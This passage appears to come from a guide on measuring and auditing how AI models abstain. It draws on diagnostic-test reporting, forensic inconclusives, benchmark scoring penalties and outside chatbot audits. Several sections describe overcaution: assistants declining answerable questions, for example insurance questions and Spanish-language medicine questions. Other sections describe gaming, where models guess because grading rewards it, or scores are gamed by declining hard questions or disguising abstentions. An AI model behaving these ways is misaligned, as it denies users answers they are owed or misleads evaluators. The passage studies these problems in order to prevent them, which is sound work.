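These figures don't show whether B was right to abstain. The evaluator can check by asking the 30 declined questions again and telling B to guess. If B gets 9 of them right, it would have scored 65% by answering everything, which is more than A, so its plain accuracy of 56% understated how many questions it could answer correctly. Abstaining lost 9 right answers and prevented 21 wrong ones, which raises B's score if the penalty L is above 9/21, or about 0.43. But if B gets 20 of the 30 right, most of the questions it declined were ones it could answer correctly, and abstaining raises its score only if L is above 2.

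### Six cells instead of four

Medical researchers usually sum up a diagnostic test in four cells, with positive and negative results in the rows and patients with and without the disease in the columns. An inconclusive result fits in none of the four. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel and colleagues proposed adding a third row. The bladder cancer scans described earlier fill the six cells like this:

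| CT scan | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 130 | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 10 | 101 |
| Negative | 8 | 497 |

Sensitivity and specificity depend on what the researcher does with the middle row:

| Treatment of the 111 inconclusive scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 130/138, 94% | 497/498, 99.8% |
| Count them as positive | 140/148, 95% | 497/599, 83% |
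| Count them as negative | 130/148, 88% | 598/599, 99.8% |
| Count them all as errors | 130/148, 88% | 497/599, 83% |
| Count them all as correct | 140/148, 95% | 598/599, 99.8% |

Shinkins and colleagues call leaving out unclear results an "unfortunately common approach". It makes the scan look almost perfect, because 99% of the clear results were correct, but only 84% of all patients got a correct result. They recommend counting unclear results according to what happens to the patient next. Doctors would still have to examine the bladder with a rigid instrument after an unclear scan, as they would after a positive one, so unclear scans should be counted as positive. The share of "positive" patients who really have cancer then falls from 99% to 58%. A hospital can use the lower figure to estimate how many of the patients it sends for the procedure will need it.

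The STARD reporting guideline requires researchers to state how they handled indeterminate results, but only 35% of studies followed this rule. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* explains the rule and also encourages researchers to report the number of indeterminate results and the reasons for them. For some tests, up to 40% of results have been indeterminate. The explanation calls counting them all as errors the worst-case scenario and counting them all as correct the best-case scenario. A reader who has both scores can see how much the conclusion depends on how indeterminate results are counted.

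The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives similar guidance to companies that submit diagnostic tests for approval. It advises against discarding unclear results and suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them as positive and once as negative. Companies should also account for every patient and report the fraction beside the percentage, as in 98.0% (490/500).

The same guidance warns against "discrepant resolution", in which researchers recheck only the cases where a new test disagrees with an older one, and correct the older result if the recheck supports the new test. Agreement between the tests can then only rise, because nobody looks for cases where both were wrong. An evaluator of an AI model makes the same mistake by rereading only the answers marked wrong and correcting the answer key whenever the model was right. A fair check also covers a random sample of the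 answers marked right.

For yes-or-no questions, an evaluator can use the six cells unchanged. For other questions, the columns can be answerable and unanswerable questions, and the rows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The cell for right answers to unanswerable questions is then always empty. The table separates abstentions on unanswerable questions, which are correct, from those on answerable ones, which may be excessive. Shinkins and colleagues keep failed tests out of the six cells and list them separately with their causes, and an evaluator should do the same with refusals and crashed searches.

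### Inconclusive results in firearms examination

Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on cartridge cases. They may conclude that two cases came from the same gun (identification), that they came from different guns (elimination), or that the marks don't show which (inconclusive). In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) gave 218 examiners 15 comparisons each. Five involved the same gun and ten involved different guns.

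| Examiner's conclusion | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 1,075 | 22 |
| Inconclusive | 11 | 735 |
| Elimination | 4 | 1,421 |

These counts support three different rates of false identification:

- 1.0%, if the 735 inconclusive results stay in the total but don't count as errors (22/2,178).
- 1.5%, if they are left out altogether (22/1,443).
- 34.8%, if each one counts as an error (757/2,178).

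Baldwin and colleagues reported the first rate. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used the second in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), giving it as 1 in 66. The third is too strict because it counts a failure to clear an innocent suspect as a false accusation. But ignoring the 735 inconclusive results is too lenient, since an innocent person whose gun an examiner can't rule out remains under suspicion. Dror and Scurich (2020), in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science*, argue that "inconclusive" can itself be an error when the marks are good enough to support a conclusion.

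The middle row is also informative. Examiners called 1% of the same-gun comparisons inconclusive and 34% of the different-gun ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.03, so an inconclusive result in this study was strong evidence that the guns were different. This is partly because some laboratories don't let examiners eliminate a gun on these marks alone, so "inconclusive" is the closest they can come to "no". An evaluator should check whether an assistant also declines mostly when the true answer is "no", because the overall abstention rate would not reveal this.

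The first way of counting has another weakness. An examiner who knows the comparison is a test can avoid every false identification by calling all hard cases inconclusive. An assistant can likewise lower its error rate by declining every hard question.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most AI tests take none of these precautions. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model believes, because an abstention always earns 0 and at least one possible answer has some chance of earning 1. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A guessed date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of such questions a model that guesses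 will outscore one that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests from four leaderboards, mostly in June 2025. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. Its judges rate replies from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or invented facts gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score lower than a reply with invented facts. On SWE-bench, which tests software repair, a model scores 0 whether it submits a faulty repair or admits that it couldn't fix the problem.

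The effect shows up in OpenAI's results for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5 mini on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and an error loses a fixed penalty, the two models tie when the penalty is 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks an error does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer GPT-5 mini.

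Kalai and colleagues doubt that more tests for invented facts would help, because developers would still choose models by the accuracy scores used in the main rankings. They want the main tests changed instead. Their review establishes what those tests reward, but it doesn't measure how strongly this influences developers.

### Telling the model how the test is scored

The proposed change is an **open rubric**, in which the evaluator explains in each question how errors and abstentions are scored. For example, the evaluator might tell the model that a wrong answer loses one point, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If errors lose no points, the evaluator tells the model this and asks for its best guess. With a closed rubric, the evaluator may deduct points for errors but doesn't tell the model. Students usually know whether an exam deducts points for wrong answers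 and guess accordingly.

In February 2026 the researchers compared the two kinds of rubric on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They ran four leading models with and without the consistency check, which compares two replies to the same question. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
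| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The closed scores at L = 0 are ordinary accuracy. Subtracting the score at L = 1 from the score at L = 0 gives the error rate, so the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors from 28% to 9%. It also lowered accuracy by 10 points, so a company that advertised accuracy would have had a reason to leave the check out.

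With the open rubric, the check raised every score in the table. The rise from 0.71 to 0.73 is for questions that state that errors carry no penalty. The model has no reason to abstain on those, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two replies instead. A developer can therefore add the check without losing accuracy, provided that the assistant is told when errors carry no penalty, which a closed rubric doesn't do.

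Stating the rubric also gives a fairer picture of what a cautious model knows. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the question asked for a best guess. In the researchers' own run of the two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5 mini trailed o4-mini, 16.0% to 20.6%, under the closed rubric and led, 21.8% to 20.2%, under the open one. GPT-5 mini's error rate rose from 21% to 77%, as it should when wrong answers carry no penalty.

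Without the check, all four models scored below 0 at penalties of L = 3 and L = 9. The check helped at these penalties too. Based on the closed scores, Gemini 3 Pro's checked answers would earn about 0.61 − 3 × 0.09, or 0.34, at L = 3. GPT-5's would score near 0, and the other two models' would score below 0.

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics better reflect real use, since users rarely state a threshold. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a stated penalty, but not whether it would be more careful about a drug dose than a film title without being told to. Testing that requires a closed rubric, with penalties based on an estimate of the harm a wrong answer to each question would do. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

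An evaluator can run both kinds of test, since they measure different abilities. The open test needs at least two penalties and more than one wording, because adding a single line changed abstention so much in Moon's experiment.

### Current scores that penalize errors

The best-known ranking that deducts points for errors comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software, all hard enough that only an expert would know the answer. The models couldn't search. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the total is scaled to run from −100 to 100.

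The prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong. This is only partly an open rubric, because it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. Without the penalty, there is no way to work out whether the model should answer when it is 50% confident or only when it is 90% confident.

Partly correct answers score 0, the same as an abstention. For example, one question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. A model that rounds when it is unsure is therefore not penalized, but it scores no higher than if it had abstained, even when the rounded answer would satisfy most users.

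When the ranking started in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above 0, and a model that always abstained would have come fourth. Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a score of 67 and 79% of the questions right. Subtracting the score from the percentage right gives about 12% wrong. The next table repeats this calculation for four models and recalculates their scores at higher penalties.

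| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | First | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | −108 | −402 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | First | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | −57 | −243 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | First | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | −5 | −149 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 | −29 |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the gain from 43 to 67 probably understates the improvement. Yet at L = 9, even the top model would score lower than if it had abstained on every question. Leaving partly right answers aside, about 87% of its answers were correct, and breaking even at that penalty requires 90%. The models weren't told they would face such a penalty, and might have abstained more if they had been.

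Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did *not* get right. For Claude 4.1 Opus that is 31/64, or 48%. For Fable 5.1 it is 24/33, or 73%, although Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers. A model that answers more questions correctly has fewer left on which to abstain, so its rate can rise while its errors fall. The measure also favors models that get almost nothing right. An earlier edition of the ranking, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, lists the lowest rate as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. In v1.1 the lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon, and another very small model comes third with 8%.

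This affects the company's main ranking too. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of the index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate". This is a change from the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, because the headline score now gives some credit for caution. But suppose that the index adds the two percentages at those weights, and that Fable 5.2 turns one abstention in every 100 questions into a right answer. Its accuracy rises from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points, but its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, which subtracts 0.14. The model's score would fall because it answered one more question correctly. A score that deducts a fixed penalty for each error doesn't have this fault.

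Developers have begun to report such scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, says that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, by less than the margin of error. If each error loses one point, as in earlier Anthropic reports, the extra right and wrong answers roughly cancel out. At L = 3, the extra wrong answers would outweigh the extra right ones, and Mythos 5 would be the better choice.

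The ranking labels Anthropic's entries "Default Fallback", which reflects another scoring decision. When safeguards block a request to one of these models, an older model can answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators of Claude Fable 5 disagreed about whether to count blocked requests as failures or use the older model's answers. Artificial Analysis used the older model's answers on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, so its result combines two models. A blocked request is a refusal rather than an abstention, so counting it as "no answer" would make the model look unsure of something it may have known.

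### How many answers a subgroup needs

Evaluators often break results down by subject, and then they face the same problem that statistical agencies have with small groups. If an assistant gets 4 of its 40 answers on medicines wrong, its error rate of 10% is as uncertain as the estimate from the small asthma sample, and NCHS would suppress it. With 20 errors in 200 answers, the rate is still 10%, but the 95% interval narrows to 6.2% to 15.0%. The interval's width is 88% of the estimate, within the limit of 130%, so NCHS would publish the rate. At this error rate, about 100 answers are enough to meet the limit.

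Abstention makes the problem worse because accuracy on answered questions is then calculated from fewer answers. The first version of AA-Omniscience had about 143 questions per topic. The model that answered least often attempted 42% of them, or about 60 per topic. If half of those 60 answers are wrong, the interval for the error rate is 26 points wide and the figure passes the rule. If only 6 are wrong, the interval runs from 3.8% to 20.5%. Its width is 167% of the 10% estimate, so the figure fails. As models improve, a breakdown by subject therefore needs more questions to be equally informative.

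A perfect result on a small sample is weak evidence too. With no errors in 40 answers, the confidence interval for the error rate still extends to 8.8%. To show that the error rate is below 1%, as a penalty of L = 99 would require, an evaluator needs at least 368 answers, all correct.

Higher penalties also make scores less stable. Model A's accuracy of 62% has a standard error of about 5 points on 100 questions. Its score has a standard error of 19 points at L = 3 and 49 points at L = 9, because each additional error lowers the score by more. If we treat the two models' results as independent, A's lead of 6 points in accuracy has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance. B's lead of 66 points in score at L = 3 has a standard error of about 24 and is much harder to explain by chance.

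The same caution applies to rankings. Jackson and colleagues scored each model on a single run because ten runs of a sample of models gave almost identical results, but those runs all used the same questions. A different set of 6,000 equally hard questions would shift a score like Fable 5.1's by about one point, which was also the gap between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the leader of the earlier ranking. If several questions come from one document, the effective sample is smaller than 6,000, as it is when a survey interviews neighbors.

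### A minimum report

The table below adapts the STARD and FDA advice to assistants. The examples describe model B, with invented details where the earlier account has none.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Every outcome, adding up to the number of questions | 100 questions: 56 right, 14 wrong, 30 abstentions, no refusals or technical failures |
| Coverage | 70/100, 70% |
| Accuracy on answered questions, with a 95% interval | 56/70, 80% (69% to 89%) |
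| Scores at several penalties, including 0 | 56 at L = 0, 42 at L = 1, 14 at L = 3, −70 at L = 9 |
| The exact instruction about abstaining, and whether it stated the penalty | "Answer only if you are confident"; no penalty stated |
| Abstentions on unanswerable and answerable questions | 9 of 10 unanswerable, 21 of 90 answerable |
| Result of asking the declined questions again and requiring a guess | 9 of 30 right |
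| Who or what graded the replies, how often human graders agreed, and how hedged or partial answers counted | A language model; human graders agreed on 194 of 200 replies; hedged answers counted as answers |
| Number of answers behind each subgroup figure, with unreliable rates suppressed | Medicines: 3 wrong in 22 answers, rate suppressed |
| Model version, date, tools and any fallback model | Version of 1 November 2026, no search, no fallback |

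## Auditing abstention in use

An evaluation before release covers one version of a model and the questions the evaluator chose. Once people use the assistant, the questions and the model change, so the company running it has to keep checking whether it declines the right questions. Pathologists do something similar with the atypia category for thyroid samples.

### Policing the atypia category

A cytopathologist who puts every difficult thyroid sample in the atypia category will rarely be wrong, but more patients will face operations and repeat needle samples. The Bethesda system therefore advises laboratories to put no more than 10% of samples in that category. Its 2023 edition kept this limit and added a suggested ratio of at most three atypia results for every malignant one (Ozcan, Gagnon and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence of Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS) in Thyroid Fine Needle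 Aspirations*).

The ratio partly accounts for differences in the patients laboratories see. Suppose two laboratories each examine 1,000 samples and put 100 in the atypia category. If one finds 50 malignant samples and the other 20, their ratios are 2 and 5. The first probably sees more patients with cancer, so its high atypia rate is easier to justify. The pathologists who first proposed the ratio also wanted a minimum of 1, because a pathologist who rarely uses the category is probably missing cancers.

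A laboratory can meet one limit and break the other. At Ozcan and colleagues' laboratory, the yearly atypia rate rose from 10.3% to 24.7% between 2020 and 2023. In the year after the laboratory adopted the new edition, the rate was 19.7%, almost twice the limit, but the ratio of atypical to malignant samples was 2.98, just within its limit. These figures imply that about 6.6% of samples were malignant.

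An average can also hide large differences between readers. Gokozan, Dilcher and colleagues (2022), in *Combining molecular testing and the Bethesda category III:VI ratio*, reviewed 7,382 samples from one laboratory. The atypia rate was 9.3% overall, within the limit, but it ranged from 4.3% to 24.2% among six cytopathologists. Their III:VI ratios ranged from 1.1 to 8.1. Some may have received harder samples, but a patient's chance of an undetermined result probably depended partly on which cytopathologist read the sample.

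Neither number shows whether the right samples are in the category, but a laboratory can investigate this by testing the cells for mutations associated with tumors. If few of a reader's atypia samples carry these mutations, the reader may be putting harmless samples in the category. If many do, some may have belonged in a more serious category. In Gokozan and colleagues' study, the mutation rate in atypia samples was between 5% and 20% for five of the six readers, and it didn't correlate with the ratio.

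The likely reason is that the ratio measures how often a reader uses the category, while the mutation rate measures what the reader puts in it. Two readers who each report 60 atypia and 30 malignant samples would both have a ratio of 2, even if 3 of the first reader's atypia samples carried a mutation and 12 of the second's did. Gokozan and colleagues therefore suggest using both measures, even for readers whose ratios look normal. Their study had only six readers, though, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

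*Exploring the atypia of undetermined significance* (2024), a study of seven readers at another laboratory, did find a correlation. Readers with higher ratios tended to have *more* positive molecular tests, which is surprising because they should have had fewer if a high ratio were mainly a sign of harmless samples in the category. One possible explanation is that some readers put likely cancers in the atypia category, which raises the number of atypia results and lowers the number of malignant ones.

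The same paper objects that the 10% limit "lacks supporting data". The laboratory it describes put 21% of its samples in the category (462 of 2,248), and its readers had reasons to question the limit, but other laboratories exceed it too. *Atypia of undetermined significance and ThyroSeq v3-positive call rates* (2024) reports a rate of 17.5% at a laboratory with 7,535 samples, where individual readers ranged from 9.9% to 36.8%. Molecular results suggested that the readers had mostly called benign samples atypical and, less often, missed more serious ones. Exceeding the limit can therefore be a useful reason to investigate, even if nobody has shown that 10% is better for patients than 8% or 15%. *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology in the Diagnostic Process*, a 2026 review, gives the limit as roughly 7% to 10%.

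### What agencies do after publication

When the Office for National Statistics set its minimum of 25 respondents for Labour Force Survey estimates, it also planned for its labor market staff and methodologists to review the number each year and confirm or change it. The share of shaded estimates is worth watching between reviews. A rising share can be an early sign of trouble with the survey, because more estimates fall below 25 respondents and get shaded when fewer people respond.

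The Census Bureau has rules for faults found after release. A manager who suspects a serious problem in a published product must tell senior management immediately. Once staff have identified such a problem, the Bureau must alert the public immediately, even if nobody fully understands it yet. The notice describes the problem, what is known about its cause and its effect on the data, and the plans for fixing it, with expected dates for revised figures. If the Bureau can't correct the error, it publishes a description of the error and its likely effects. It must also reply to users who report errors and explain any decision not to make a correction.

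A company that discovers its assistant has been giving a wrong dose could follow the same steps. Unlike an agency, it may also be able to contact the people who received the wrong figure. That depends on whether it keeps records of conversations and users were logged in, so the company should decide in advance how it would reach them.

### One month's audit

These practices suggest a monthly audit with four parts:

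1. Count the abstentions by subject and user group, using the reason codes to keep refusals and failed lookups separate.
2. Draw a random sample of the declined questions, have the same model answer them out of the users' sight, and grade the answers.
3. Draw a random sample of the answers that users received, grade them, and look for ones the assistant should have withheld.
4. Repeat a fixed set of questions after every change to the model or its tools.

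The graders should get the answers from the second and third parts mixed together. If they know which answers the assistant withheld, they may judge those more harshly.

Suppose a pharmacy chain's assistant receives 20,000 questions in November. The company has set cut-offs of 50% for questions about its stores, 90% for medicines and 75% for insurance, which correspond to error penalties of 1, 9 and 3. The table counts only abstentions with the code "not known", and all its figures are invented.

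| Subject | Questions | Declined | Abstention rate | Cut-off | Right when made to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores | 12,000 | 360 | 3% | 50% | 90 of 200, 45% |
| Medicines | 6,000 | 1,200 | 20% | 90% | 130 of 200, 65% |
| Insurance | 2,000 | 440 | 22% | 75% | 170 of 200, 85% |
| All | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | | |

The overall rate of 10% would be acceptable in pathology, but the assistant declined too many insurance questions. It would have answered 85% of those it declined correctly, with a 95% interval from 79% to 90%, and the company requires only 75%. Each answer would have earned 0.85 − 3 × 0.15, or 0.4 points on average, so the assistant gave up about 176 points by declining all 440 questions. On the other two subjects, the withheld answers averaged below 75% accuracy, as they should.

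Next, the auditor grades 400 of the 4,800 answers users received about medicines. Of these, 372 (93%) are right, which seems to meet the 90% cut-off. But the software also recorded a confidence score for each answer, and the auditor uses it to separate the least confident quarter.

| Medicine answers shown to users | Right | Accuracy | Average points at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident quarter | 78 of 100 | 78% | −1.2 |
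| The rest | 294 of 300 | 98% | +0.8 |

The company should have withheld the least confident quarter, about 1,200 answers that month. That would have prevented about 264 errors and lost 936 correct answers, for a net gain of 1,440 points. A single wrong answer wouldn't have proved this, because even answers that are 98% likely to be right are sometimes wrong, so the auditor has to look at groups of answers with similar confidence.

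Some answers are mistakes regardless of the cut-off. The graders mark 12 of the 400 as replies to questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as a child's weight. The assistant should have asked for the missing detail, even when its guess was right. At that 3% rate, the month would contain about 144 such replies, with an interval of about 75 to 250.

The auditor also compares customers who wrote in English with those who wrote in Spanish:

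| Questions about medicines | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Declined | 900, 18% | 300, 30% |
| Right when made to answer | 90 of 150, 60% | 40 of 50, 80% |

The assistant declined to answer Spanish speakers more often, although a larger share of the answers it withheld from them were correct. Its confidence scores are probably too low in Spanish, perhaps because the company recalibrated them on English questions. But the two groups may also have asked about different medicines. The auditor can check this by translating a few hundred questions and sending each one in both languages.

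Suppose the company now answers all the insurance questions and withholds the 1,200 doubtful answers about medicines. The assistant would decline 2,760 questions a month, or 13.8%. It would be more useful and less dangerous than before, but it would exceed a 10% limit on declined questions. Declining 40% of questions about medicines would still be poor service, so the company should also connect the assistant to a medicines database.

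### After an update

A new version of a model can decline the same share of questions as the old one but choose worse ones to decline. Suppose both versions decline 100 of the 500 questions about medicines in the fixed set, but only 60 of these are the same. The old version correctly answered 36 of the 40 questions that only the new one declines, and the new version correctly answers 22 of the 40 that only the old one declined. The update therefore produces 14 fewer correct answers and 14 more errors, which lowers the score by 140 points at L = 9.

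*From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites evidence that fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can weaken a model's ability to abstain, so the auditor should recheck abstention even after an update meant to improve something else. The auditor should also regularly replace part of the fixed set of questions, in case they end up in training data or their answers change.

A company that rents its model from a developer may not know when the developer has updated it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine developers that sell access to their models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model being served was the one that had been tested for safety. All nine gave their models dated or numbered identifiers, but only five documented an identifier that customers could use to stay on one version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat"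 from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it more than once. Changes to the instructions, search tool or safety filters around a model can also alter its behavior without changing its name.

Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring developers to disclose or re-evaluate any change that affects a model's capabilities, shifts its behavior or replaces certain components. A company that can't count on such notices can run its fixed set of questions every week and start a full audit when the answers shift.

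*Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems that produced no warning during tests of whether models could tell children from adults by voice. In the first case, a faulty software library garbled the recordings sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model still gave an age for 70 of the 84 clips, and its average estimate for children aged 5 to 10 was 36.8 years. It declined the other 14 clips, or 17%. After the researchers updated the library, it declined none. The higher abstention rate was a symptom of the fault, but the researchers spent months testing other explanations, such as background noise.

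Their second problem came in May 2026, when OpenAI retired an audio model in the middle of the study. The researchers asked its successor whether the children were over 13 and whether they were over 18, 924 times each, and never got an answer. When they asked for an age instead, they sometimes got an offer to help and a request for the recording they had already sent. They couldn't rule out that the audio had failed to arrive. Neither problem produced a warning or an error code.

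A TB laboratory would have caught both faults with its control wells. An auditor can run a similar check by sending the assistant a few questions every day that it always answers when working properly, and a few that it always declines. If the responses to either group change, the auditor should check the software before looking for a fault in the model.

The same study shows why an auditor must also check what happens after an abstention. An age check must treat each user as a child or an adult, even when the model gives no answer. On one set of six-second clips, GPT-4o Audio Preview gave a usable answer only about a third of the time, and 42.5% of those answers wrongly said that a child was over 13. If the product treats users as children when there is no usable answer, it misclassifies 14.7% of the time. If it treats them as adults, it misclassifies 80.1% of the time. For the model that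 never answered, the two figures are 0% and 100%, and neither measures its ability to recognize a child.

### Outside audits

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims from the news. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* sorts the replies into three groups. A "debunk" refutes the claim, a "non-response" neither repeats nor refutes it, and "misinformation" repeats it, with or without a caveat. The "fail rate" counts both non-responses and misinformation.

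According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard saw this as a trade-off, since chatbots had begun to search the web and stopped declining to answer. But it acknowledged that the fail rate, which counts both false claims and non-responses, improved from 49% to 35%. The next table adds the July 2025 round, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), and scores all three rounds with a fixed penalty for each false claim.

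| Round | Debunk | Non-response | False claim | Fail rate | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 51% | 31% | 18% | 49% | 51 | 33 | −3 |
| July 2025 | 75% | 5% | 20% | 25% | 75 | 55 | 15 |
| August 2025 | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% | 65 | 30 | −40 |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, debunks rose by 14 percentage points and false claims by 17. The 2025 chatbots therefore did better only if the penalty for a false claim is below 14/17, or about 0.8. Anyone who thinks that repeating a false claim does as much harm as refuting one does good should prefer the more cautious 2024 chatbots. The fail rate can't reflect this preference because it counts a non-response as no better than a false claim, so it rewards guessing just as right-or-wrong grading does.

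The July figures cast doubt on the size of the change. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, the rate of false claims would have risen by only two points. Each round uses new claims, and ten claims are a small sample, even if they produce many replies. The August 2025 claims may have been harder for the chatbots to check.

The prompts also differ from ordinary use. NewsGuard puts each claim to the chatbots in a neutral question, in a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and in a prompt written by someone trying to get around the safeguards (Euronews, 2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that web access and a greater willingness to answer also made the chatbots more useful for some questions, a benefit that a test of only false claims can't measure.

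NewsGuard now publishes its results quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That figure leaves out non-responses. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May and published the results in June in a report that readers must register to download.

*AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) also tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found that fail rates varied by language, exceeding 50% in Russian and Chinese. Because the fail rate combines false claims with non-responses, it doesn't show whether the chatbots misled Russian speakers more often or just failed to answer them more often. The pharmacy's auditor needed separate figures for the same reason.

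The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC used more ordinary questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 real questions from their audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 replies from May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies, most often with sources, and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%.

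The assistants declined to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including extra questions that individual broadcasters added, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. The two rounds used partly different versions of the products, some of them paid in the first round and free in the second, so changes in the models may not explain the whole drop. The researchers left declined questions out of the ratings. This hardly affects the results because there were so few, but it would matter a great deal for an assistant that declined 30% of questions.

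In some cases, the journalists thought an assistant should have admitted that it didn't know. Assistants did especially badly when asked how many people had died in an earthquake in Myanmar, a figure that kept changing. Even leaving sourcing aside, 47% of those replies had significant problems. Perplexity found nothing from a Georgian broadcaster about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. It treated the lack of coverage it found as a "no", like the model that denied the existence of copper horse armor. The EBU's accompanying guide for developers lists both an overconfident tone and refusing to answer legitimate news questions as errors.

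The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still cites the October 2025 results.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports a more favorable result. NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines and found that the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if it did nothing to challenge a false narrative, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Such comparisons help estimate the harm of abstaining, because someone who gets no answer from a chatbot may turn to a search engine and find something worse.

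None of these audits re-asked the declined questions to see whether the chatbots had been right to decline. Outsiders could do this by rephrasing a question or insisting on a best guess, although Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms of use that may discourage independent testing.

### Gaming the audit

A cap on abstentions can make an assistant start guessing again. Suppose the pharmacy chain's managers impose a 10% limit after the company has corrected its cut-offs. The assistant would have to answer 760 more questions a month. If it shows doubtful answers about medicines, 78% of which are right, customers will receive about 167 more wrong answers, and the score will fall by 912 points. A cytopathologist under pressure to stay below 10% could start calling atypical cells benign. One under pressure to meet the ratio could also call more samples malignant,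 and some patients would then have surgery they didn't need.

The company could also meet the cap without improving anything, by recording abstentions as refusals or having the assistant give vague replies such as "That depends on several factors." The auditor should count every reply that doesn't answer the question, however the company records it. A limit on the abstention rate works better as a trigger for an investigation than as a target that managers have to meet. The thyroid laboratories used a limit this way when they tested their atypia samples for mutations.

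Abuse is possible in the other direction too. An operator could claim that its model is uncertain in order to deny service to people it doesn't want to serve. A lender, for example, could send certain applicants into a long review instead of openly rejecting them. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, designed a check for this:

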